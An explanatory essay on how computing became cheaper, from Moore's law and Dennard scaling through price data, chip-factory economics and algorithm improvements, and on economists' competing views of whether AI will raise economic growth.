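# Cheaper Computing and Economic Growth, from Moore's Law to AI

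## What does the argument say?

For about sixty years, the price of computing has fallen steadily and very fast. Chipmakers fitted ever more transistors, the tiny switches that do a computer's arithmetic, onto each chip. Programmers found quicker methods, and factories and data centers grew. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, pointed out the chip trend in 1965. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Many economists, executives and officials credit the fall in price with much of the economic growth of the same decades. Many of them also expect artificial intelligence (AI) to continue the pattern.

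Their argument contains four claims, and a reader can accept some of them and reject the rest:

- Computing became exponentially cheaper: its price fell by a roughly constant percentage every year, for decades.
- The fall in price raised output across the economy, including in industries that make no computers.
- The gains compounded. Cheap computing helped engineers build the next generation of machines, and each drop in price opened uses that had cost too much before.
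- AI continues the process.

Price records show that computing became cheaper, and hardly anyone disputes this. The effect on output is harder to measure because it depends on how the economy would have grown without computers, which nobody can observe.

Compounding means that better computers cause further improvements in computing, and the evidence for this is mixed. Engineers do use computers to design chips, so the loop exists. But the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) reports in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* that doubling the density of a chip took 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as it had in the 1970s. Increasing density got harder faster than computers made it easier, so continued progress required more researchers.

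The claim about AI combines a measurement of its current cost, which anyone can look up, with a forecast of how it will affect output. That forecast is still mostly a matter of opinion.

### Who makes the argument

The best-known AI version of the argument is "Three Observations", a February blog post by Sam Altman (2025) of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Altman argues that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each equal gain takes a multiple of the resources the last one took. He gives two reasons why the spending is still worthwhile. The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and lower prices lead to much more use. The economic value of further intelligence also rises so steeply that he sees no reason for exponential growth in investment to stop soon.

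Altman compares the tenfold yearly fall in the price of AI with Moore's law, which "changed the world at 2x every 18 months", and calls the AI trend "unbelievably stronger". Over 18 months, Moore's law gives a factor of 2 and the AI trend a factor of about 32. (The usual period for Moore's law is two years. Over half a century, doubling every two years multiplies the transistor count by about 33 million, and doubling every 18 months by about 10 billion.) His example is the price per token, the unit of text, roughly a word fragment, that companies use to price AI. It fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. That is much faster than his tenfold rule, so a single pair of models is probably a poor guide to the trend.

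He is vaguer about output. He writes that AI may turn out to be "like the transistor economically" but doesn't estimate what transistors did for the economy, which is the step doubters attack. His argument about compounding is in a second post, "The Gentle Singularity", from June 2025. It describes researchers using AI to speed up AI research, a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", while the money AI earns leads companies to build more infrastructure to run it.

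The White House Council of Economic Advisers, a small group of economists who advise the president, published *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* in January 2026. The Council expects AI to start "a new wave of profound economic transformation". It reports that token prices fall at least 9-fold a year and, for some models, up to 900-fold. It also likens AI's scaling laws to Moore's law. Scaling laws describe how models improve regularly as developers use more data and computing power.

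That second comparison is loose because Moore's law is about getting more for the same money, while a scaling law predicts how much better a model will get if its developer spends more. By the Council's figures, the cost of training a model grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2024. The falling token price is the better parallel. Both documents also come from people with a stake in the answer. Altman's company sells AI, and the Council's paper ends with a defense of the administration's AI policy.

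Kevin Warsh, chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, made a bolder version of the case on November 16, 2026. He said that AI "could supercharge idea generation" and that growth could then stay well above its long-run average (Rugaber 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*, Associated Press). He spent more time than in earlier speeches on the risks, including a fall in share prices and a rise in unemployment if the returns on AI investment disappoint.

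The main doubters are Robert Gordon of Northwestern University, Daron Acemoglu of MIT, and Jones (2026). Gordon thinks computers boosted growth less, and for a shorter time, than electricity and the engine did. Acemoglu's estimate in the Council's table is that AI will add only 0.9 to 1.6% to US output over ten years. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones argues that the tasks machines cannot yet do will hold back the gains from those they can. He still expects AI to be the most transformative technology of the modern era, and in 2023 he wrote that Moore's law was "likely responsible for a large fraction" of recent growth, but he doubts that the gains from AI will come quickly. In the model of Jones and Tonetti, automation makes growth accelerate, but remarkably slowly.

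### The terms

Much of the disagreement turns on a few measures. An insurance office can illustrate most of them.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Labor productivity | Output per hour worked, adjusted for inflation | Clerks settle six claims an hour where they used to settle five, a rise of 20% |
| Capital deepening | Growth in the amount of equipment and software per hour worked | The office buys each clerk a faster computer |
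| Total factor productivity (TFP) | Output growth that more labor and more capital do not explain | The same clerks with the same computers settle more claims once a manager drops a needless approval step |
| Quality-adjusted price | The price of a fixed amount of performance | This year's $1,000 laptop does twice the work of last year's $1,000 laptop, so the quality-adjusted price has halved |
| Level effect | A one-time rise in output | New software makes the office 5% more productive, and growth then returns to its old rate |
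| Growth effect | A lasting rise in the rate of growth | Productivity used to rise 2% a year and now rises 3%, every year |

Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that remains after economists subtract the contributions of labor and capital. It therefore includes the effects of better methods and of any errors in measuring labor and capital. Some statistical agencies call TFP multifactor productivity.

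The size of a claim about AI depends on whether it describes a level effect, which is a one-time rise in income, or a growth effect, which is a lasting rise in the growth rate. Jones gave an example of a level effect in a talk at Stanford in May 2026. Software makes up about 2% of US gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what the country produces in a year. On Jones's assumptions about how tasks fit together, if firms and households suddenly had unlimited free software, the country would get a one-time gain of about 2%. A growth effect is small at first but becomes much larger. If growth rose from 2% to 3% a year and stayed there, income after 35 years would be about 40% higher than on the old path, and the gap would keep widening.

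It is easy to confuse a change in the level of GDP with a change in its growth rate. The Council of Economic Advisers lists nine estimates of AI's effect on GDP, from about 1% to "≥45%". Eight of them are level effects. The last, from a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson, is a growth rate of 45% *per year* in a world where machines can do every human task, which the Council's note to the table only partly explains. Ten years of that growth would multiply output about 41-fold, so the figure is hardly comparable with the other eight.

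As a historical comparison, the Council estimates in the same paper that the IT revolution raised US GDP by about 14%, using a 2010 report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. That increase in the level of GDP would equal six or seven years of ordinary growth. The evidence for it is thin, though, because it rests on one think tank's round figure of $2 trillion, divided by 2009 GDP.

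### Three meanings of "efficiency of scale"

People who explain cheap computing by "efficiency of scale" can mean at least three different things, and each has its own limits.

Cheaper computing may mean smaller transistors. If a chipmaker shrinks its transistors, more of them fit on the same piece of silicon, and each one costs less as long as the cost of the silicon does not rise just as fast. The shrinking eventually has to stop, because a transistor cannot be smaller than the atoms in it.

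The argument may be about larger production runs, which lower the cost per chip through what economists call economies of scale. A chip design costs the same whether the company sells a thousand chips or a billion. A $1 billion design adds $1,000 to the cost of each chip if the company sells a million, $10 if it sells 100 million, and $1 if it sells a billion. Almost all of the saving comes early, so a firm that is already huge has little left to gain this way.

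People who link cheaper computing to growth may instead mean copying. Jones writes in the 2023 paper that one computer makes one worker more productive, and a million workers need a million computers. But any number of people can use the same idea at once. Software is close to a pure case of this, because writing a program may take years while the marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit) is almost nothing.

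AI only partly fits the copying argument. A company can copy a trained model as easily as any other file, but inference, or running the model to produce answers, uses chips and electricity every time. Altman expects the cost of intelligence to eventually converge to near the cost of electricity, which would be very low but not zero. Customers might still pay more than that. In an August 28, 2026 speech published by the Federal Reserve, Warsh asked whether token prices for older models will fall to their marginal cost, and left the question open.

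### Two percent a year

Yet US GDP per person has grown steadily, at about 2% a year, for 150 years. Jones plots it on a ratio scale, where equal vertical distances represent equal percentage gains, and a straight line fits it very well. The series dips during the Great Depression and jumps during the Second World War, then returns to the line.

Growth of 2% a year compounds, because each year's growth applies to everything that earlier years added. A quantity that grows at *g* percent a year doubles in about 70/*g* years, so at 2% income per person doubles about every 35 years. A year's growth is worth $1,000 on an income of $50,000, and $2,000 a generation later, when income has reached $100,000. Over 150 years, the same rate multiplies income about 19-fold. The rule also converts a doubling time into a growth rate. Doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law, means growth of about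 35% a year if compounded continuously, or 41% from one year to the next.

Growth has been steadier than its sources. Jones attributes 1.3 points of the 2% annual growth since the 1950s to TFP, 0.5 to more schooling, and 0.2 to a rise in the share of people with jobs. Schooling has since nearly stopped rising. More than half of the TFP part, 0.7 points, came from putting a growing share of the economy's effort into research, and that share cannot rise forever either. Jones does not count computing separately. Any contribution it made is included in the other figures, so we cannot tell from the 2% record alone whether cheaper computing mattered a great deal or hardly at all.

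### The puzzle

In the published version of his 2026 essay, Jones observes that the computer on a reader's desk has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. On the blog Conversable Economist (2026), the managing editor of the journal that printed the essay quotes the passage and asks what someone in 1970 would have predicted from that number alone. That person might have predicted mass unemployment or an economy nobody would recognize. The increase in computing power is even larger for an ordinary person, since hardly anyone in 1973 had a top computer to themselves.

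A 100-million-fold increase over half a century is between 26 and 27 doublings, or about one every two years, so Moore's law held. Income per person grew 2% a year over the same period, so it did not quite triple.

One explanation for why computing didn't speed up growth is that it never mattered much. Another is that it mattered a lot, and growth would have slowed without it. Electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet didn't speed up growth either, and Jones suggests that a big new technology every few decades may be what kept growth from slowing as older sources ran down. Both explanations fit steady growth, so choosing between them takes direct estimates of what computing added in each industry and year.

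The common claim that AI will do for growth what computers did implies, going by the record, growth of about 2% a year. In his May 2026 talk, Jones called this the "business as usual" scenario and described it as pessimistic but possible. A forecast of faster growth needs a reason why AI is different from earlier computers. The most serious one offered is Warsh's, that AI may generate ideas. In Jones's theory, long-run living standards depend on how many people are searching for ideas, so machines that also searched for ideas could raise the growth rate itself. In 2023, Jones concluded that theory allows this but history gives reasons for caution.

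## How did computer hardware become so much cheaper, and is it still doing so?

Computing became cheaper mostly because smaller transistors cost less to make. A factory makes chips on a wafer, a round slice of silicon, and processes the whole wafer at once. Processing a wafer costs about the same whether its transistors are small or large. If engineers shrink the length and width of a transistor by 30%, it covers about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5), so twice as many fit on the wafer and each costs about half as much.

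At a symposium recorded in the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004), the University of Texas economist Kenneth Flamm calculated how quickly transistors become cheaper. If the cost of processing a wafer stays the same, the cost of a transistor falls 21% a year when the number on a wafer doubles every three years, and 29% a year when it doubles every two. Costs fell faster for memory chips in the 1970s and 1980s, at about 37% a year, because wafers also became cheaper to process. The industry moved from a three-year to a two-year cycle around 1995, and *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*, by the Harvard economist Jorgenson (2004), links that change to chip prices falling much faster.

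*Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore 1965) was also about cost. Putting twice as many components on a simple chip nearly halves the cost of each, since the silicon and the package around it cost the same. But one bad component can ruin the chip, so the share of chips that work, called the yield, falls as the number of components rises. The cost per component is lowest where these two effects balance, which in 1965 was at about 50 components. Moore saw this number doubling roughly every year and forecast that it would reach 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component, and 65,000 by 1975. Moore's law therefore began as a claim about the number of components that made each one cheapest, not the largest number engineers could put on a chip.

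Ten years later Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the gains since 1959 into their sources. The component count of the most complex chips had risen about 65,000-fold. Larger chips explained a factor of about 20 and finer lines a factor of about 32. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called device and circuit cleverness, such as wasting less space between components. He thought designers had at most another factor of four to gain from cleverness, and so he expected doubling to slow to every two years by the end of the decade. (The popular figure of 18 months is in neither paper.)

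He was right about cleverness, and the trend came to depend mainly on finer printing. At the symposium where Flamm spoke, Randall Isaac of IBM credited finer printing with half of the gains in components per chip, and cleverness and larger chips with only a quarter each.

### Why smaller transistors were also faster

For about thirty years, smaller transistors were cheaper and faster, and they used less power. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues explained why in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974). They considered what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor, and the voltage that drives it, by the same factor. A typical factor from one generation of chips to the next was 1.4, a reduction of about 30%.

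1. The transistor covers half the area, so twice as many fit on the chip.
2. The current through it falls by a factor of 1.4, along with the voltage. Power is voltage times current, so each transistor uses half as much.
3. Twice as many transistors at half the power give off the same total heat as before.
4. To switch on or off, a transistor has to move a certain amount of electric charge. That charge halves while the current falls only 1.4-fold, so the transistor switches 1.4 times as fast.

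Each new generation could therefore perform about 2.8 times as many operations a second (2 × 1.4) on the same area of silicon, using the same power. Engineers call this Dennard scaling. The IBM team tested it by building transistors in two sizes, one five times smaller than the other. The electrical measurements matched closely once the team rescaled the axes by five.

They also found that the small current leaking through a switched-off transistor did not scale. Lowering the voltages increases this leak, but in 1974 it was too small to matter for most chips.

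### The price of a calculation since 1850

William Nordhaus of Yale compiled the longest record of computing prices in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), which covers 253 devices, from pencil and paper and the abacus to the personal computers of 2006. He measures speed relative to a person working by hand, who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80.

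No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so he linked several. He used addition time for the early machines, formulas based on memory and arithmetic speed for the mid-century ones, and standard sets of test programs for recent ones. To get a cost per calculation, he assumed annual interest of 10%, annual depreciation of 10% and 2,000 hours of use a year, then added an estimate of running costs.

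By his estimate the inflation-adjusted cost of a calculation fell about 7 trillion-fold between 1850 and 2006. Measured against wages, it fell 73 trillion-fold.

Nearly all of that came after the Second World War. Before the war, the best machines were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person working by hand, and they improved slowly. In Nordhaus's data, rapid improvement began around 1944, when computers ran on relays and vacuum tubes, two decades before Moore's paper. It has continued through several complete changes of technology. Between 1982 and 2001, Nordhaus finds, performance grew about 18% a year faster than Moore's law for transistor counts would imply, as one would expect if each transistor was also getting faster.

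Nordhaus's trillion-fold comparison links one test to the next, which could let errors accumulate, so he checked the result directly. A colleague had a Dell computer do 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. By that test, the machine was 470 billion times as powerful as a person, close to the linked index's figure of 410 billion. The figures before 1945 are much rougher, and estimates for the early machines differ by as much as a factor of three, but that is small compared with a factor of trillions.

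A more serious limit is that Nordhaus priced only computation, while people buy whole computers. In late 2005, an $809 Dell contained a $218 processor, and disks, cases and assembly did not become cheaper nearly as fast as computation did. Jorgenson reports that the price of logic chips fell about 1,900-fold between 1985 and 1996, close to halving every year. But chips account for less than half the cost of a computer, so computer prices fell much more slowly. Official price indexes recorded an even slower fall.

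### Big factories and long practice

Shrinking is one reason that chips became cheap. Volume is another, and it works in two ways.

The first is the cost of the factory. Tom's Hardware puts the cost of a new plant for the most advanced chips, with a capacity of about 20,000 wafers a month, at $25 billion to $35 billion. Take $30 billion and suppose the plant runs full for ten years. It processes 2.4 million wafers, so each wafer carries $12,500 of the cost of the plant. If a wafer holds 600 chips and all of them work, that comes to about $21 a chip. If customers order only half as many, the plant still cost $30 billion, and the figure rises to $42. (The example leaves out interest, wages and materials.)

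A factory has limited capacity, unlike a chip design, which can be used for any number of chips. Once this factory reaches its limit of 20,000 wafers a month, doubling output means building a second one for another $30 billion, so the cost per chip stays at $21. Spreading the cost of a plant over more chips can explain why a few giant firms make most advanced chips, but it cannot by itself explain why prices have fallen for sixty years.

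The second way is practice. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, reported that the labor needed to build an airplane fell by about 20% every time the total number built doubled. Wright's law is the general rule that cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative output. The cost after making *x* units is the cost of the first unit times *x* to the power −*b*, where a larger *b* means faster learning. For a 20% saving per doubling, *b* is about 0.32.

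Suppose a chip costs $100 when a company has made one million of them, and the cost falls 20% each time the total number made doubles. The chip costs $80 after two million, $64 after four million and $51 after eight million. After ten doublings, at about a billion chips, it costs under $11. Each doubling takes twice as many chips as the last, so a company that has already made many chips cuts its costs slowly unless its sales keep growing.

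Much of the learning in a chip factory raises the yield, the share of chips that work. If only a third of the 600 chips on a wafer work in a new plant's first months, each good chip carries about $63 of the plant's cost, instead of the $21 it would carry if they all worked. Engineers then track down the sources of the defects. Moore thought that no law of nature prevented a yield of 100%.

It is hard to tell whether practice in making chips caused their price to fall or whether they would have become cheaper over time anyway. Suppose cumulative output doubles every year and each doubling cuts cost by 20%. Wright's law then makes the same prediction as a simple time trend in which cost falls 20% a year regardless of output. The two predictions differ only if the growth rate of output changes, and chip output grew exponentially for decades. If cumulative output began to double every two years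 instead, Wright's law would predict a fall of about 11% a year, while the time trend would still predict 20%. Even then, cause can run the other way, since cheaper chips sell in larger numbers.

The schedule itself may also have helped keep Moore's law going. Until 2015, the industry published a shared roadmap with target dates for each generation of chips, so that makers of lenses, chemicals and machinery could start their research years ahead. Soft Machines' blog post *Economics after Moore's Law* credits the roadmap with helping to bring about the future it described. Flamm suggested that Moore's law held partly because everyone believed it would.

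Historical data fit two explanations for the fall in hardware costs about equally well. Costs may fall as manufacturers gain experience, in which case today's enormous orders for AI chips will make later chips cheaper. Or costs may fall over time regardless of how much is produced, in which case buyers are mostly paying more to get chips earlier.

### The end of free speed

Dennard scaling stopped in the early 2000s because of leakage. A transistor blocks current with an energy barrier, but heat gives a few electrons enough energy to cross it. Lower voltages require a lower barrier, and according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), leakage grows about tenfold for each tenth of a volt taken off the barrier. The barrier started at about 0.8 volts, so engineers could lower it for decades while leakage remained negligible. Eventually leakage used a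 noticeable part of a chip's power, and they had to stop lowering the barrier.

Without the lower voltage, a chip with twice as many transistors, each running 1.4 times as fast, uses twice the power of the chip before it. If the power has to stay the same, only half the transistors can run at that speed, so the gain is 1.4-fold instead of the earlier 2.8-fold.

Chip designers had already raised speeds faster than Dennard scaling allowed in the 1990s, which made chips give off more heat. If both were made with the same manufacturing technology, Intel's Pentium 4 would be about six times as fast as its older i486 but would use 23 times the power. A fan can cool a chip that gives off up to about 130 watts, and the fastest processors were close to that limit. The speed of a single processor had grown by more than 50% a year for 16 years, but then its growth slowed sharply.

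Transistors kept shrinking after 2005, but this no longer made processors faster automatically. Chipmakers responded by putting several slower processors, called cores, on each chip. Two slow cores get more done per watt than one fast core, but only when a programmer can divide the job between them. Much existing software had to be rewritten before firms saw any benefit.

### Has the price kept falling?

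Diane Coyle and Lucy Hampton of the University of Cambridge extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, took the scores of processors on a standard set of test programs and matched them with prices from retail and hobbyist databases. Nordhaus reports his rates in natural logarithms and they report theirs in base-10 logarithms, so the printed numbers look wildly different. Converted to ordinary percentages, the average yearly falls in the cost of a calculation are:

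| Period | What the researchers priced | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | Calculators and early computers | Under 1% |
| 1945–1955 | Computers | 36% |
| 1955–1965 | Computers | 35% |
| 1965–1975 | Computers | 30% |
| 1975–1985 | Computers | 19% |
| 1985–1995 | Computers | 52% |
| 1995–2006 | Computers | 46% |
| 2000–2005 | Processors only | 36% |
| 2005–2015 | Processors only | 19% |
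| 2015–2022 | Processors only | 3% |

The rows up to 2006 are from Nordhaus and the last three are from Coyle and Hampton. The two sets aren't fully comparable, because one covers whole computers and the other processors.

The cost of computing has not fallen at a steady rate. The decline slowed to 19% a year in the decade after 1975, for reasons Nordhaus could not determine, and then sped up to more than 50%. So the 19% rate from 2005 to 2015 is within the historical range, but the 3% rate is outside it, at least since the Second World War.

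But that 3% is unreliable. It averages four tests, and on one of them, which measures how quickly a chip finishes a single job of decimal arithmetic, the cost of computing rose by about 15% a year. Coyle and Hampton suspect that demand from AI and similar uses pushed up the price of chips that are good at this. On the other three tests, the cost fell by an average of about 9% a year. The test scores also come mainly from servers, so they may be a poor guide to laptops and phones.

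Graphics chips, which now do most AI work, became cheaper faster than ordinary processors. How much they add to the overall decline in the cost of computing depends on their share of the world's computing, which nobody has measured well. Coyle and Hampton tried three assumptions about that share and estimated that the cost fell by between 4% and 17% a year from 2015 to 2022. Even 17% is well below half the annual rate of the two decades before 2006.

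They date the slowdown to the mid-2010s and no earlier. Their own figures for processors are hard to reconcile with that, because the annual price decline had already slowed from 36% to 19% after 2005. The fall in computing prices seems to have slowed twice, first when processors stopped getting faster automatically and again about ten years later.

### When transistors stopped getting cheaper

The second slowdown came soon after transistors stopped getting cheaper. Chipmakers name each generation by a length in nanometers (billionths of a meter), and smaller numbers are newer. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports an analysis by Milind Shah of Google, who found that the cost per transistor stopped falling at the 28-nanometer generation, which went into mass production in 2012. Zvi Or-Bach, who runs a chip-technology company, had reached the same conclusion in 2014.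 Newer generations still packed transistors more densely, but the machinery to print them cost so much more that the savings disappeared.

The cost per transistor may even be rising in the latest generations of chips. The industry analyst Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, argues that it rises at the 2-nanometer generation and the one after it at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia and Apple. He is a consultant writing for investors, and outsiders have to estimate TSMC's costs because the company does not disclose them.

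Press estimates of wafer prices are uncertain. Design & Reuse, a trade site, puts a 3-nanometer wafer at about $20,000 and a 2-nanometer wafer at $30,000 or more, but PhoneArena cites a later report that puts the 2-nanometer wafer at only $22,000 to $24,000. To keep the price per transistor level, a 2-nanometer wafer would have to hold at least 50% more transistors than a 3-nanometer wafer at the first price, but only 10 to 20% more at the second. Depending on which estimate is right, the price per transistor could rise clearly or stay roughly the same.

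These prices also include TSMC's profit, and a company can charge more when it has more orders than it can fill. A rise in wafer prices is therefore weaker evidence about technology than a rise in the cost of making wafers.

Computing can still get cheaper, because designers can get more work out of each transistor. Graphics chips do this by running thousands of simple calculations side by side. But for most of the period since 1965, smaller transistors alone gave chip buyers a large improvement every two years, and that seems to have ended.

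### Eighteen times the researchers

The 18-fold rise in chip researchers that Jones cites comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper he wrote with Nicholas Bloom, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing chip companies' total research spending by the wages of skilled workers. As that number rose between the early 1970s and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept growing by about 35% a year.

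In 2014, 18 times as many researchers as in 1971 produced the same rate of growth in the transistor count, so each contributed one-eighteenth as much to it. Research productivity therefore fell by about 7% a year, halving roughly every ten years, and the industry had to double its research effort every ten years to keep the growth rate steady. Taken literally, if the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, the transistor count in 2014 would have been growing by only about 2% a year.

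That last step probably goes too far. Research budgets also pay for work unrelated to density, such as cutting power use or designing new products. Firms may also have hired however many people they needed to meet the roadmap's deadlines, with rivals duplicating one another's work. Both would inflate the count. But even if half of the 18-fold rise were spurious, each researcher would be contributing about a ninth as much as in the early 1970s. Soft Machines quotes a figure from the same research of about an eightfold rise between 1995 and 2015, which would make most of the increase recent.

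Research is a fixed cost, like a factory, and the industry could pay for 18 times as much of it because it was selling vastly more chips. It can keep increasing its research spending only while the market keeps growing, and AI now provides much of that growth. Fortune (2026) reports that TSMC raised its planned investment for 2026 to between $60 billion and $64 billion, up from $52 billion to $56 billion. It spent $40.9 billion in 2025 and $29.8 billion in 2024, according to the market research firm TrendForce.

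### The price rises of 2025 and 2026

Some of the most important prices have risen since 2025. Federal Reserve staff economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that prices have surged for goods that go into data centers, especially memory chips, because demand has exceeded the capacity to make them. Memory had been getting cheaper at a double-digit rate for most of its history. Software prices have risen too. Together these increases were large enough to push up headline inflation, the overall rate at which consumer prices rise, and the economists expect that prices for data-center goods may rise further for a time.

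It looks much more like a shortage than a change in the technology, and there are a few reasons to think so.

Prices rose for the chips that data centers buy, but not for all others. TechInsights' *Semiconductor Wafer Pricing Bottoms in 2025* (2026), published in April, describes a recovery led by memory, which it attributes to tight supply and AI demand, while the chips that control electric power were still under pressure. The recovery followed a sharp fall in wafer prices in 2023 and 2024. A steep drop followed by a jump points to a market swinging between glut and shortage rather than a technology that has run out of improvements.

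Memory prices have also fallen faster than their trend before, by about 60% a year between 1995 and 1999. Flamm correctly treated this as a temporary burst and predicted that the rate would return to about 40%.

Supply is also slow to respond. According to TrendForce, TSMC chairman C.C. Wei expected the company's 2026 investment to add little to output that year and only marginally more in 2027. Buyers who need chips sooner have to outbid others. TSMC mostly makes processors. Memory makers have their own schedules, but their plants also take years to build.

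The decline in hardware prices had already slowed before the shortage, though. Prices will probably fall once enough new plants open, perhaps steeply if the companies overbuild. There is little reason to expect them to halve every year again, because the cost per transistor had stopped improving more than a decade before the AI boom began. If memory is still more expensive around 2029 than it was in 2024, even with the new plants running, the shortage will have been the wrong explanation for high prices, or at least an incomplete one.

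## What did better software and larger scale add?

The cost of doing a job on a computer is the number of calculations the job takes multiplied by the cost of each one. Chipmakers lowered the cost of each calculation, but the number of calculations depends on the software. Researchers found methods that need far fewer calculations, while many everyday programs came to use far more than necessary.

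### Why a better method matters more on big problems

An algorithm is a step-by-step method for solving a problem. Suppose a shop owner has a list of daily profits and losses and wants to find the run of consecutive days that made the most money. Computer scientists call this the maximum subarray problem, and it also comes up in genetics. The obvious method is to add up every possible run of days separately, which takes on the order of *n*³ steps for a list of *n* days.

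The best method goes through the list once, which takes about *n* steps. For each day, it finds the best run ending on that day, which is either that day alone or that day added to the best run ending the day before. It also records the highest total so far.

| Days in the list | Steps, obvious method | Steps, best method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 100-fold |
| 1,000 | 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 million-fold |
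| 1 million | 1 billion billion | 1 million | 1 trillion-fold |

At a billion steps a second, a computer would need about 32 years to search the million-day list by the obvious method and a thousandth of a second by the best one. The Computing Community Consortium (2024), a group that promotes computer science research, compares this trillion-fold gain with a 30,000-fold gain from 30 years of better hardware. With the obvious method, a machine 30,000 times as fast would cut the 32 years to about nine hours. Given the full 32 years, it could search a list only 31 times as long, because the number of steps grows with the cube of the list's length and 31³ is about 30,000.

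A million days is more than 2,700 years, so no shop needs the better method. But a human genome has about three billion letters.

### How often algorithms beat hardware

The maximum subarray problem is an extreme case. For a broader view, Sherry and Thompson gathered 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021). Each family contains all the methods that exactly solve the same problem, such as sorting a list. They calculated each family's average yearly improvement and compared it with how much processors sped up on a standard set of test programs between 1978 and 2017.

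| Size of the problem | Families that improved faster than hardware | Yearly gain of the median family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand items | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million items | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion items | 43% | 28% |

The median algorithm family improved faster than hardware only on problems of about a trillion items. Just under half of the families hardly improved, in some cases because the known algorithm was already the best possible. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. In these families, the first algorithm typically needed exponentially more steps as the problem grew, while a later one did not. Faster chips barely help an exponential algorithm, because if each extra item doubles the work, a computer twice as fast can handle only one more item in the same time.

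Unlike chips, which improved smoothly, algorithms improve in rare, large jumps. These jumps have become less common. In the 1970s researchers found 23 new algorithm families and improved 34% of those already known, and both rates fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson aren't sure why. Researchers may have found the easy improvements first, or moved on to approximate methods, which their survey leaves out.

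The survey counts theoretical steps, and an algorithm with fewer steps can still be slower in practice. For example, the record-setting algorithms for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) have so much overhead that nobody uses them. Sherry and Thompson checked the 65% of algorithm families for which they could reconstruct the overhead and found that such cases are rare.

A bigger limitation is that every textbook problem counts equally, however much of the world's computing goes into it. Programmers also have to adopt an algorithm before anyone benefits, and the blogger David Mytton, in *Paper notes*, asks how many published algorithms ever reach the programs most people write. The 43% figure therefore doesn't measure how much the world has saved on computing by using better algorithms.

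### Planning problems

Commercial planning software gives better evidence, because companies pay for it and its makers test each new version against the old ones. Much of it does linear programming, which finds the best plan when the goal and the limits are all simple sums. A classic example is finding the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements. According to Bixby's *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012), solving a version with 77 foods took 120 days of human work in the late 1940s. In 1953 a slightly smaller version took about eight hours on an early calculating machine, much of that time spent feeding in cards by hand.

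Linear programming methods improved greatly after the mid-1980s, when most specialists thought they had matured. Robert Bixby, who created the program CPLEX, tested its versions from 1988 to 2004 and found that better methods had made it about 3,300 times as fast. Better machines contributed another factor of 1,600. Together, the two gains made it about 5.3 million times as fast, so a problem that took two months in 1988 took about a second in 2004. Methods have improved little since 2004, according to slides from Gurobi Optimization (2017), which sells a rival program.

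Progress lasted longer on harder problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many refineries an oil company should build. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that, on the same hardware, programs for such problems doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) estimates that better methods brought a 780,000-fold gain between 1991 and 2015, while hardware brought a gain of about 570,000-fold over nearly the same period.

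These figures depend heavily on how the tests treat problems that the old program could not solve. Testers usually stop a program after a few hours and record the time limit as its result, even if it would have needed years. Andrea Lodi, an optimization researcher, compared the 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX on 1,734 problems and found a typical speedup of only about 68-fold. Doubling every 13 months would have given about 28,000-fold over the same 16 years. Both the small and the large figures can be accurate, but "780,000 times faster" probably describes the hardest problems much better than the ordinary ones.

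SAT solvers are programs that work out whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a set of logical rules, which engineers need to know when they check chip designs. To compare progress in software and hardware, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving*, ran new solvers on 20-year-old computers and 20-year-old solvers on new computers. The two pairings solved a similar number of problems, according to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which measures software progress in AI.

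Hardware accounts for more of the improvement in other areas. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) attributes between 49% and 94% of the improvement in each of chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration to computing power. In all five, equal gains in performance required exponentially more computing.

Splitting the credit between hardware and methods is somewhat artificial, because faster machines also make new methods possible. Bixby notes that the computers of the 1970s let researchers try ideas that would have been unworkable on earlier ones. As a rough guide, better methods contributed about as much as better hardware in the fields that researchers have studied closely, and almost nothing in many others.

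### Software that wastes speed

In 1995 the Swiss computer scientist Niklaus Wirth complained that software was getting slower more rapidly than hardware was getting faster. Programmers now call this Wirth's law. A related joke went, "What Intel giveth, Microsoft taketh away." *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) points out that the joke dates from a time when people bought computers and software as separate products.

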